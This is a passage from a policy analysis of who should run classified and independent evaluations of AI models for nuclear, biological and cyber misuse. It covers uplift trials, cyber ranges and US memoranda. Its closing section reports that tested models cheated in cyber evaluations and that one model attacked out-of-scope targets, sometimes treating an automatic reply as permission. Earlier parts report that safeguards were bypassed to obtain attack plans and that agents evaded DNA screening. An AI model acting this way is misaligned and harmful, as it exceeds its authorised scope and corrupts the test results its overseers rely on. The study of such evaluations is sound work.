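| Nuclear and radiological | Energy Department, mainly through the NNSA, to seek the same within 120 days | No agency named |
| Chemical and biological | Energy Department, Department of Homeland Security and AI Safety Institute to write a roadmap within 210 days | No agency named |

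The nuclear instructions were the most detailed. The Energy Department was to complete its first evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of the NNSA receiving it. The department would test the model largely as supplied and, where appropriate, with changes that might make it more capable. It also had to report to the president every year on its findings and whether its methods were good enough.

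For biology, a roadmap was to specify how many classified evaluations the government needed, of what kind, and how urgently. The Energy Department was to set up a pilot project with facilities for classified tests, and the Department of Homeland Security was to help judge whether proposed tests were feasible and what their results meant. No agency was ordered to build a testing programme like the NSA's. This fits the idea that biology depends less on classified knowledge, though the drafters may simply have found no agency with an obvious claim to the work.

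The roadmap also had to include safeguards so that nobody "misconstrued" the tests as "offensive capability development". The risk of such suspicion is a real drawback of secret government tests in biology. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing biological weapons but has no inspection system, so other countries cannot easily check what a classified programme on AI and pathogens is for. A university or non-profit that tests openly is less likely to raise that suspicion.

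Little of this division still has legal force. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump's replacement for the Biden memorandum, rescinded that memorandum and its associated guidance on 5 June 2026. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, also treats the Biden memorandum as replaced.

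The NSA still has a cyber role, which now rests on Executive Order 14409. The Energy Department keeps its powers over nuclear data because they come from statute. According to NIST, the government's testing agreements with developers still allow work in classified environments. But the deadline for nuclear evaluations, the annual reports and the biological roadmap are no longer binding, nor is the rule that agencies send their test results to the AI Safety Institute within 30 days.

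The public text of the new memorandum mostly covers the government's own use of AI, and it does not assign tests for nuclear, chemical or biological misuse to any agency. A classified annex, due within 90 days of the memorandum, may have assigned them, and agencies can also test without such an order. The public therefore cannot tell who, if anyone, is responsible for classified biological tests, even though biological misuse is one of the two risks for which the case for government evaluators matters most.

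### Dangerous results, unreleased models and private questions

Hazardous findings initially belong to whoever runs the test. If a model produces restricted nuclear data, the Atomic Energy Act applies. For an unclassified finding in biology or cybersecurity, the main restrictions are usually the tester's contract and judgement.

The Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, made one such finding in November 2026. Its investigators used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to develop detailed plans for terrorist attacks, despite the models' safeguards (Dille, 2026, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*). There is good reason to keep the plans private, along with any wording that got past the safeguards. But these are commercial products, and anyone with an account could have tried the same thing. A private tester could have done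 the work under a contract that required telling the developers first, as security researchers usually do with software flaws. Government knowledge might have helped the tester judge whether the plans would work.

Developers decide who may see their company secrets, which are protected by trade-secret law and nondisclosure agreements. Executive Order 14409 lets the government accept terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property in return for early access. A developer could put the same terms into a contract with a private evaluator. Public bodies have a modest advantage because a specific federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose trade secrets without authority. A model without safeguards also needs protection from theft. A government building may be safer than a small non-profit's office, but the developer can instead keep the model on its own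 computers and give testers remote access.

Governments also have dealings with developers that outside testers don't. In February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to "immediately cease all use" of Anthropic's technology after the company refused to enable mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Nextgov's *Trump directs government to 'immediately cease' using Anthropic technology* (2026). An NNSA spokesperson then told Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 9* that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all uses of the company's technology. On its face, that review covered the joint nuclear work, which was unrelated to the dispute.

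If only the government can run a test, a political quarrel can stop it. The White House's June 2026 memorandum partly deals with this problem. It directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but allows exceptions of up to a year, including for "test and evaluation arrangements".

Of the secrets in these tests, private questions need the least government help to protect. Whoever writes them can keep them in a locked file, and a contract can bar the developer from storing them when the tester sends them to the model. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a programme NIST has started that grades models on data nobody else has, and a university could do the same. For private questions, ownership is a bigger worry than security clearance. Scale holds the private questions in DualChem, and Meta, whose models such tests may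 cover, bought a 49 per cent non-voting stake in Scale in 2025.

Technology may also reduce the need to trust the tester. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that NIST's testing centre began working with OpenMined, a non-profit, in March 2026 on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential. One general approach is to put the model and the questions into a sealed computing environment that releases only the score, so that the developer never sees the questions and the tester never sees the inside of the model. This suits automatic tests better than red-teaming, because red-teaming requires experts to read long answers and think of the next question.

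### Clearances as an alternative to government staff

A tester does not have to be a civil servant, even when the test needs classified background knowledge. Defence companies' staff have held security clearances for decades. Investigators check a person's background, the employer provides secure premises, and the person sees only what the job requires. Thurnherr and colleagues doubt that private organisations can do classified work on a large scale. The weapons laboratories are a partial counterexample, though the government owns the sites and pays for nearly everything.

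Clearances have their own drawbacks. An agency or a cleared employer has to sponsor each applicant, and the checks can take months. With few exceptions, applicants also have to be American citizens. That rules out many AI researchers in the United States, whose AI industry owes much to people who moved there from abroad, as the White House's 2024 memorandum acknowledged. The memorandum encouraged agencies to use faster clearance procedures to make up for their shortage of AI talent.

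Its replacement addresses the same problem differently. Agencies may help AI companies vet their staff, and the government's personnel office was to start building a reserve of outside AI experts to help with national-security questions. Both measures could increase the number of people able to run a classified test. But the government decides who gets and keeps a clearance, so a cleared evaluator has some reason not to embarrass it. A publicly appointed evaluator who needs a clearance is therefore independent of the developer but less independent of the government.

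### Facts that become dangerous together

Secrecy is a strong reason to involve government when writing or marking a test requires classified knowledge. This is true of most serious nuclear tests, some cyber tests and a smaller share of biological ones. Secrecy is a weaker reason when the material to protect is hazardous findings, company secrets or private test questions. Those require a tester who is secure, independent and bound by contract, which can be a public body or another organisation.

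Supporters of government testing can reply that facts judged harmless one at a time, as in this analysis, can become dangerous in combination. In 1979 the US government obtained a court order to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The author, Howard Morland, said he had pieced it together from unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. American classification rules have long allowed officials to classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal something that none reveals alone.

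The point applies especially to biological tests. A team that goes through 200 published papers and picks out the steps at which most people fail has made something more dangerous than any single paper. AI models may also be good at combining information in this way. The 2024 memorandum warned that AI systems had already extracted hidden information from redacted and anonymised data.

This is a good reason to vet the people who write such tests and to store the questions securely. It is a weaker reason to have officials write the tests, because most of the people who can pick out the right steps from those papers work outside government. The government also usually can't classify a private team's collection of public facts unless it pays for the work or otherwise controls it.

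The danger of combining questions supports a narrower job for government: having a cleared official read the questions before anyone uses them. A private team may not realise that five of its questions together reproduce something a classified programme discovered, and only someone who has seen the classified work could warn them. Reading the questions would take far less time than writing and running the whole test. But the official often couldn't explain an objection without revealing the secret. The team would have to drop the questions on trust, and anyone who later tried to repeat the test would not know why they were missing.

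## How models are tested for help with engineered pathogens

The cheapest way to test whether a model could help someone engineer a pathogen is to ask it a set of biology questions, which an official with a security clearance could read in an afternoon. Evaluators also have specialists question the model freely, give it multi-step tasks to complete on its own, and compare how beginners do with and without its help, sometimes in a laboratory. The more expensive tests more closely resemble the real danger, but they take months, and developers have often replaced the models by the time the results come out.

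### Question sets and expert red-teaming

Biologists write a set of questions once, and a program can then put them to every new model and mark the answers. In some of the hardest questions, the model must work out how to fix an experiment that has gone wrong. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 beat 94 per cent of virology experts in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialities.

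*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that the o3 result applies to beginners. Experts write these questions in technical language, but a beginner may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. Written questions also can't measure whether someone can keep cells alive and free of contamination for weeks. A draft NIST guide to automated tests contains a similar warning. According to the summary in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), these tests suit structured tasks with checkable answers and work less well when people are part of what the evaluator wants to measure.

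Expert red-teaming, in which a biologist probes the model by hand, better shows the most that a knowledgeable person could get out of it. It costs more, since a specialist may spend days on one model, and two specialists may disagree about the results. It doesn't show how much the model would help a beginner either, because a specialist immediately sees mistakes that a beginner might miss. An answer that sounds alarming may be in any textbook, so someone has to check what a search engine would have found.

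A public body can hire or pay the outside biologists who have the skills for both kinds of test, but so can a developer.

### Tasks with several steps

An *agent* is a model that uses software and works through many steps without a person directing each one. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on three kinds of task: writing code for robots that handle liquids, designing pieces of DNA that join together, and getting DNA orders past the screening that suppliers use to catch dangerous sequences. Every agent tested did better than the median expert on all three.

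Some of the work was also checked in three laboratory experiments. A robot ran scripts that OpenAI's o4-mini-high had written, and the assembled DNA had the expected sequence. This weakens the argument that models can't do much harm because they can't do physical lab work, although assembling DNA is still a long way from producing a working virus. The tasks require both biology and programming, and the median biologist may not be much of a programmer, so part of the agents' lead probably comes from the programming.

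A successful answer to the screening task is itself hazardous. The evaluator should store it securely and report the weakness to the DNA suppliers, who can fix it. A non-government evaluator can do both, though a government could require suppliers to act on the report.

OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, have also tested a model's ideas in the laboratory. They had GPT-5 improve a procedure for copying DNA over several rounds of experiments. They chose a simple experimental system and measured how well the model proposed and revised ideas, not whether a beginner could carry them out. This is evidence that a developer can get laboratory testing from a private partner.

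### Trials that stop at a plan

Uplift trials compare people who use an AI model with people who don't. In the cheaper trials, participants write a plan or complete a set of computer exercises.

Two small trials from late 2023 and early 2024 found that AI models gave no statistically significant help with planning a biological attack, according to Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) in *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*. In one trial, experts with GPT-4 scored higher on all five measures than experts without it, but the differences were too small to rule out chance.

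Scale AI, SecureBio and researchers at Oxford and Berkeley later got a much stronger result. Beginners with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet across eight sets of computer-based tasks, according to a review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026). The beginners with AI models also did better than trained experts on several of the sets.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes the newest trial, which was small. Beginners had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, relying only on their assigned model, which was either an unreleased version of Reflection's Beam or the Chinese model Kimi K3. Evaluators checked the plans for 14 elements that a plan would need to work. A private firm, Nemesys Insights, wrote the marking scheme with help from two outside influenza specialists.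 Nobody tried the plans in a laboratory, so the trial couldn't measure manual skill, access to materials or whether the plans would have worked.

Reflection compared Beam with Kimi K3 to learn how much releasing Beam would add to the existing risk. That is a reasonable question for a company deciding on one release, but if every developer compares its new model with one that is already available, each increase can look small while the total keeps growing. Five successive models that each raise the risk by 10 per cent would together raise it by 61 per cent (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61), and none of the five comparisons would show it. Someone has to test all the models against the same fixed baseline, such as a search engine without AI. A public body is well placed to do that because it deals with several developers and has no release of its own to decide on. A non-profit with steady funding could also do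 it.

### The Active Site laboratory trial

Very few people have tested whether AI helps beginners with physical laboratory work. Until 2026, the public laboratory trials were short or had at most ten participants. Hong and colleagues, most of whom worked at the research group Active Site, ran a much larger trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025.

The researchers recruited 153 people who had spent no more than two weeks on the relevant kinds of laboratory work. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects. An independent statistician split them into two groups using random numbers published by NIST, so anyone can check that the draw wasn't rigged. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without safety classifiers. The other 76 could use the internet with AI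 tools blocked.

The participants then worked alone in a real laboratory for eight weeks, four hours a day. Their tasks modelled *reverse genetics*, which means making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Each task came with a goal but no instructions, and participants had to choose the materials they needed from a stock list that included irrelevant ones. The virus was a harmless type that researchers use to carry genes into cells. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

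The researchers had decided in advance that the main result would be the share of people who completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference well within what chance would produce.

Other results were more favourable to the AI group. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without it, a difference just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059, against the usual threshold of 0.05). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent, and the difference was significant. That comparison is weaker evidence, because excluding people who attended less often can make the randomly assigned groups less comparable. When the researchers broke the tasks into 22 smaller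 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues also built a statistical model that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The effect could therefore be anything from a modest hindrance to a substantial help, and the estimated probability that AI helped at all was 85.5 per cent. For the whole sequence of three core tasks, the same model gave an estimate of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. That is less than half the uplift of nearly 3 that would result from multiplying 1.4 by itself for each core task.

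### Why the result leaves room for disagreement

Nine people finished the core tasks. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher completion rate, at 7.8 per cent. The researchers had chosen the size of the trial expecting many more people to succeed. The outside experts and *superforecasters* (people with a strong record of predicting events) surveyed in a companion study had also expected many more to succeed.

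| Share completing the core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption behind the trial's size | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed even a large effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of completing the sequence, and a 73 per cent chance if AI had tripled them. The trial is therefore decent evidence that AI did not have the enormous effect some people feared, but it cannot rule out a smaller one. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* similarly expresses "some confidence there was not a large effect".

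Explanations for why the models didn't help more also differ. One is that laboratory work depends on skills that text can't teach. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, people in the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping them, while people in the other group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

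A second explanation is that the models gave bad advice. They were often wrong when participants had to choose pieces of DNA and chemicals. SecureBio and RAND, a non-profit research organisation, later analysed the participants' conversations and found that incorrect advice was frequent, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. If wrong answers were a large part of the problem, newer models may already have removed some of it, whereas a better chatbot would change little if the main obstacle was manual skill.

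The participants may not have used the models well, either. They had four hours of training, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of sick-looking cells is an obvious thing to ask about. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so heavier use alone doesn't seem to have helped.

The choice of participants also affects the result. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete beginners, because they can ask more precise questions and check the answers. The Active Site trial found no sign that experience changed the effect of AI on growing cells, but it was a weak test of this idea because nearly all the participants were beginners. The trial also didn't closely resemble a real attack. Participants got a working laboratory and materials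 for free, and they practised separate tasks without joining them into one project. But they also had to stop after eight weeks and couldn't ask anyone for help, restrictions that a real group wouldn't face.

### Models since mid-2025

The trial gives no direct evidence about the models of late 2026. Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026, and by November Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, as Zvi noted in the newsletter *AI #195*. Even the newest models in the trial were available to participants only near the end, GPT-5 with about two weeks left and Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models, but these are at an early stage.

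Repeating the Active Site trial for every important model would be very expensive. Participants attended 37 sessions on average, about 22,600 paid hours in total, and the trial also needed staff, materials and laboratory space. The next trial would probably need to be larger or longer, because this one had too few successes.

So developers have to decide without this kind of evidence. Anthropic published a system card, a document about testing, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. The card treats the model as having reached the company's CB-1 threshold, which covers help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, but not its CB-2 threshold, which covers help with new kinds.

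That judgement is compatible with the Active Site result. The models are about a year apart, and a company can treat a threshold as reached as a precaution, on weaker evidence than a scientist would want before reporting an effect. A trial with beginners is also of little use for assessing CB-2, since anyone trying to design a new kind of pathogen would probably already know a good deal of biology. Anthropic wrote both thresholds and decided for itself which its model had reached, so the system card is not an independent opinion.

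### Which capabilities to test for

Much of the disagreement about results comes from disagreement about what the tests should detect. Pannu and colleagues argued in 2024 that testing for "bioweapons planning" is inadequate because the term is ambiguous and leaves too much out. A person can write a competent plan for something that would harm very few people, and a laboratory accident during well-intentioned research can start an epidemic.

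A later version of the paper, *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, proposes instead that evaluators begin with capabilities that could make it easier to create something that causes a pandemic in people or a similar disaster in animals or plants. Toxins and germs that don't pass between victims can kill many people, but the damage stops by itself, whereas a pandemic keeps spreading and there may be few chances to contain it. Because testing takes so much effort, Pannu and colleagues want evaluators to focus on the worst outcomes first.

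They also want tests to focus on what a model can do rather than on a list of named pathogens. They accept that a list gives everyone a clear rule, but modern biotechnology can transfer a dangerous trait from one organism to another, so an organism with a harmless-looking name may still be dangerous. A list can also lead people to assume wrongly that anything not on it is safe. American rules on risky laboratory research have moved in the same direction and give the highest priority to experiments that could increase a pathogen's pandemic potential, whichever pathogen the scientist starts with.

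Putting pandemics first seems right when deciding what to test, but a model could substantially help attackers with modest ambitions without ever showing a pandemic-scale capability, and such attackers are probably more common than those who want a pandemic. Pannu and colleagues acknowledge that traditional biosafety focuses more on common, smaller risks. A capability is also harder to score than a plan for a named virus. Reflection's 14 elements were possible because specialists know what working with the 1918 virus involves, and nobody could write an equally firm scoring scheme for a pathogen that doesn't exist.

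Their argument also applies to models that chatbot tests don't cover, which learn from genetic sequences or protein structures instead of ordinary text. University researchers build many of these models. When Pannu and colleagues wrote, no third party had published a biosecurity assessment of any of them. As a precaution, one academic team left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its model's training data. The model was freely available, and within weeks other scientists had trained it further on data about those viruses. University teams rarely have money for safety testing, so a public body could contribute more by testing their models than it does by repeating tests that a rich developer has already paid for.

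### What a government could add at each step

Pannu and colleagues drew on decades of published debate between scientists and officials about risky research to decide which capabilities matter. Unlike the writers of a nuclear test, they did not need secret information. A government can still improve the threat model by telling a private team what sort of people have tried to get biological weapons. If most of them had some university training, a trial with complete beginners is testing the wrong group, and the team could recruit different participants.

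Not many people know how to design the more expensive tests. Alex Kleinman, who co-led the Active Site trial, also worked on *ABC-Bench*. Two other members of the trial team, Shen Zhou Hong and Xavier Roberts-Gaal, co-wrote *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026), on the methods of uplift studies, with a group from RAND and six universities. If a government institute hired a handful of these people, it would gain a lot of expertise, but the private groups that might check its work would lose it.

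Alternatively, a government body and a company can share the work, as CAISSI and Scale did for chemistry with DualChem. They announced their partnership in February 2025, according to FedScoop, so their first test came out about 20 months later. The models' behaviour in that test differed significantly from experts' assessments of how serious each question was. A public body's knowledge of past weapons programmes could be most useful in making such assessments, which tests in biology would need just as much.

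The Active Site trial didn't need a restricted laboratory, though government's access to such laboratories is the usual argument for having it run the tests. The trial used a laboratory at biosafety level 2, the second of four levels, which is ordinary for universities and companies. Government laboratories can run such trials too, and Los Alamos National Laboratory has tried a small one with its own untrained employees. But neither the laboratory nor the relaxed safeguards on the models gave government an advantage over a private group.

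Checking a plan like those in the Beam trial would be different, because American rules restrict who may hold the reconstructed 1918 virus. Scientists at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reconstructed it with outside colleagues in 2005, and a federal advisory board reviewed the research before publication. A public laboratory would be the natural place to repeat any of that work, but it is doubtful that anyone should make a dangerous virus to check an AI model's instructions. No ethics board would let beginners try it, and a success by professionals wouldn't show what a beginner could do. Harmless substitutes avoid most of these problems and remove most of the need for a restricted laboratory.

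The case for government is stronger for handling and judging the findings. An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security considered the risks of publishing the Active Site trial before authorising publication. Two of the trial's funders, Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body founded by AI developers), each had a representative on that board. There is no sign that this affected the paper. The researchers had registered their main measure before the trial began, and the funders had no authority over the design. But a developers' organisation had a say in whether the public would see evidence about developers' products. If the trial had found a large effect, that would have been an uncomfortable position, and a public official without a stake in the industry would have been a better choice for the seat.

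Common rules for such decisions would help, and a public body can write them without running any trials. On 24 November 2026, CAISSI published the first public draft of SP 2400-801, on good practice in measuring uplift. Comments are open until 22 February 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), where "SI" means "super intelligence". The draft follows an earlier guide to automated tests, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presented as voluntary. A public consultation lets the private groups that have run uplift trials correct the government's methods, which is harder when an agency develops them in secret.

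Even a good method doesn't determine how much uplift is too much. Executive Order 14409 provides for a threshold for cyber capability, but the government has not settled one for biology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that private forecasters would associate a fivefold uplift in a future trial with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. Their estimates of biological risk moved much closer together after they saw the Active Site result and one another's forecasts, which may partly reflect learning from the evidence and partly a tendency to move towards the group.

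The same forecasters had expected AI to more than double the completion rate in the trial, so their view of the next step deserves some caution. The risk from a given uplift also depends on how many people are trying. An uplift of 1.3 could matter a great deal if hundreds of people try every year, and hardly at all if one person tries in a decade. Intelligence agencies are better placed than a research group to estimate how many people are trying, but they have been badly wrong about biological weapons, most famously in Iraq before the 2003 invasion, when outsiders could not examine most of the evidence.

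## How models are tested for attacks on critical infrastructure

Unlike evaluators of pathogen risk, evaluators of cyber risk can let a model carry out a whole attack, because they can build a computer network just for the test. UK AISI published several tests of this kind in 2026. Most imitate an office network, but the worst harm would come from an attack on the machines that run a power grid or a waterworks.

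### Isolated hacking exercises

The simplest cyber tests are *capture-the-flag* exercises, which human hackers also use for practice. The model gets a flawed program or system and has to exploit the flaw to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. A computer can check the answer instantly, so these exercises are about as cheap to run as a set of biology questions. UK AISI uses 95 of them at four levels of difficulty. Two security firms, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular, helped build the advanced ones, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

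No model could solve the expert-level exercises before April 2025. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73 per cent of the time a year later.

UK AISI also estimates how long each exercise would take a human expert, and uses this to work out the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. According to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, only the six longest exercises would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview later solved all six every time, even under a tight limit on how much text it could process, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five every time. If the strongest models solve every exercise, the test can no longer show which of them is more dangerous.

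These exercises also leave out most of what makes a real intrusion difficult. The model is given a system known to have a flaw, and it needs only one skill at a time. A real intruder must work out which of several hundred machines is worth attacking, then use what they find there to reach the next one.

### The Last Ones

A *cyber range* is a simulated network on which a model can attempt a whole attack. Academic researchers have built some. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) includes ten small ranges, several of them from public sites such as VulnHub and GitHub. Anyone can repeat a test on these public ranges, but a model's training data may include the solutions.

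UK AISI builds its own tests. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and divides an attack on it into 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

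In May, UK AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives GPT-5.5's result in an earlier round as 2 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to separate models with results that close.

A small gain in reliability at each step can greatly raise a model's chance of completing a long attack. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, a model would need a 96.3 per cent chance of success at each one to finish 3 times in 10, and 98.4 per cent to finish 6 times in 10. This estimate is rough because real steps differ in difficulty and a model can retry some of them, but it helps explain how Anthropic could double the completion rate without renaming the model. A public body that had tested only the first version would have published a success rate half that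 of the second.

The Last Ones starts with the model already connected to the network. Nobody defends the network, and the model isn't penalised for setting off alarms, which probably makes the attack much easier. If each of the 32 steps had a 5 per cent chance of alerting someone who would then shut the intruder out, a model that made no technical mistakes would still finish undetected only about 19 per cent of the time (0.95³² ≈ 0.19). Because the test had no defenders, UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" but could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

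### Zero Energy

UK AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. SpecterOps, an American security firm, helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no deliberate route to the target, and it has stronger access controls and automated protection on its machines. The model's task was to gain administrative control of the research part of the network.

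In results published on 1 December 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the median cost of a successful run as $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which took 15.4 hours, and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, which took 42.6 hours. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges.

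UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. UK AISI, a public institute, badly underestimated how fast models were improving despite having early access to them and years of test results.

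The network was also less secure than its designers intended. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they still had no passwords. UK AISI's review missed the mistake, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed, so the test is better evidence that the Astra models outperform it than that they can break into a network as secure as its designers intended. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, reports that the next version will test models from outside the network as well as from inside.

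Other conditions favoured the models. UK AISI tested them without safeguards. One important Windows protection was off because it did not work properly in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. No security team was watching. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, wrote that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-secured organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team.

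But real companies have weaknesses that Zero Energy lacked, such as forgotten machines and staff who click on malicious links. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

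### From an office network to a power station

A power station or waterworks usually has an office network, with email, billing and staff accounts, and a separate *industrial control system* that runs the physical process. Sensors in the control system measure quantities such as pressure or voltage, and small computers called controllers open valves and switch circuits in response. An attacker who takes over the whole office network does not necessarily gain control of the physical process.

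Past attacks show that a breach of a company's office network can lead to a shutdown of physical infrastructure. Hackers spent months inside Ukrainian power companies' office networks before cutting power to about 225,000 customers in December 2015. They reached the control systems from there and used the operators' own software to switch off the supply. Engineers restored it within hours by working the switches by hand at the substations. In 2021, criminals attacked the business computers of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States. The company shut the pipeline as a precaution, and it stayed shut for about five days.

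A high score on a simulated office network is therefore worrying for infrastructure even if the model lacks any knowledge of turbines, but it is weaker evidence that the model could cause lasting physical damage. To cause such damage, an attacker has to understand the industrial process and the particular equipment, and mistakes are easy to make. In 2017, hackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and set off an emergency shutdown, apparently by accident, and were discovered as a result.

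UK AISI tests models on Cooling Tower, a simulated seven-step attack on an industrial control system (Help Net Security, *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*). In April 2026, the first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete it because it got stuck on sections that involved ordinary office computing. UK AISI warned that this did not show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, since it had never properly reached them. The newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts in May. No model had done so before, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

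Those three successes are the most direct evidence in UK AISI's published results that a model can attack an industrial system, but they are weak evidence. A simulated controller does what its programmers thought a controller would do. A real one may be 20 years old and attached to a pump with its own mechanical safety valve, and an engineer who notices something odd can switch the pump to manual. Old equipment can also make an attack easier, because operators often leave known flaws unfixed for years to avoid a shutdown. A simulation could therefore make an attack look easier or harder than it really is. Zero Energy contains no industrial equipment, so the Astra models' success on it shows only that they could probably get through the office part of such an attack.

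### Attacks that nobody requested

All these ranges measure what a model can do when someone tells it to attack. Evaluators also have to watch for attacks that nobody asked for. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that UK AISI found every model it tested tried to cheat in some of its cyber evaluations, by doing something prohibited or outside the test's scope to reach its goal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 per cent of tests. A high score may partly reflect cheating, so someone has to read the run records to find out.

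In September 2026, UK AISI published the results of a test of whether GPT-6 Astra would attack targets outside the scope of its task. The test ran in a simulation with no connection to live systems. UK AISI used a pre-release version of the model and switched off the classifiers that normally block cyber attacks. GPT-6 Astra completed an unrequested attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

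The test's design may explain part of that result. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission first, which the older models never did. It got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval. It might have attacked less often if a tester had answered "no". But UK AISI also rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope, and the model still occasionally attacked others.

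The model may also have noticed that it was in a simulation. If it treated the test as a game, it might behave better on a real network. UK AISI considers this the test's main limitation, though it thinks the model could attempt the same thing outside a simulation. This is plausible because OpenAI's agents have already broken into real systems, including the Australian government's Medicare statistics portal.

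OpenAI's own tests had ranked the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test that used the hardest tasks from the evaluation in which OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face in July. OpenAI planted tempting targets around the tasks to see whether a model would attack them instead of doing its work. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in 56 per cent of tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also calls the new model better at staying within its authorised scope.

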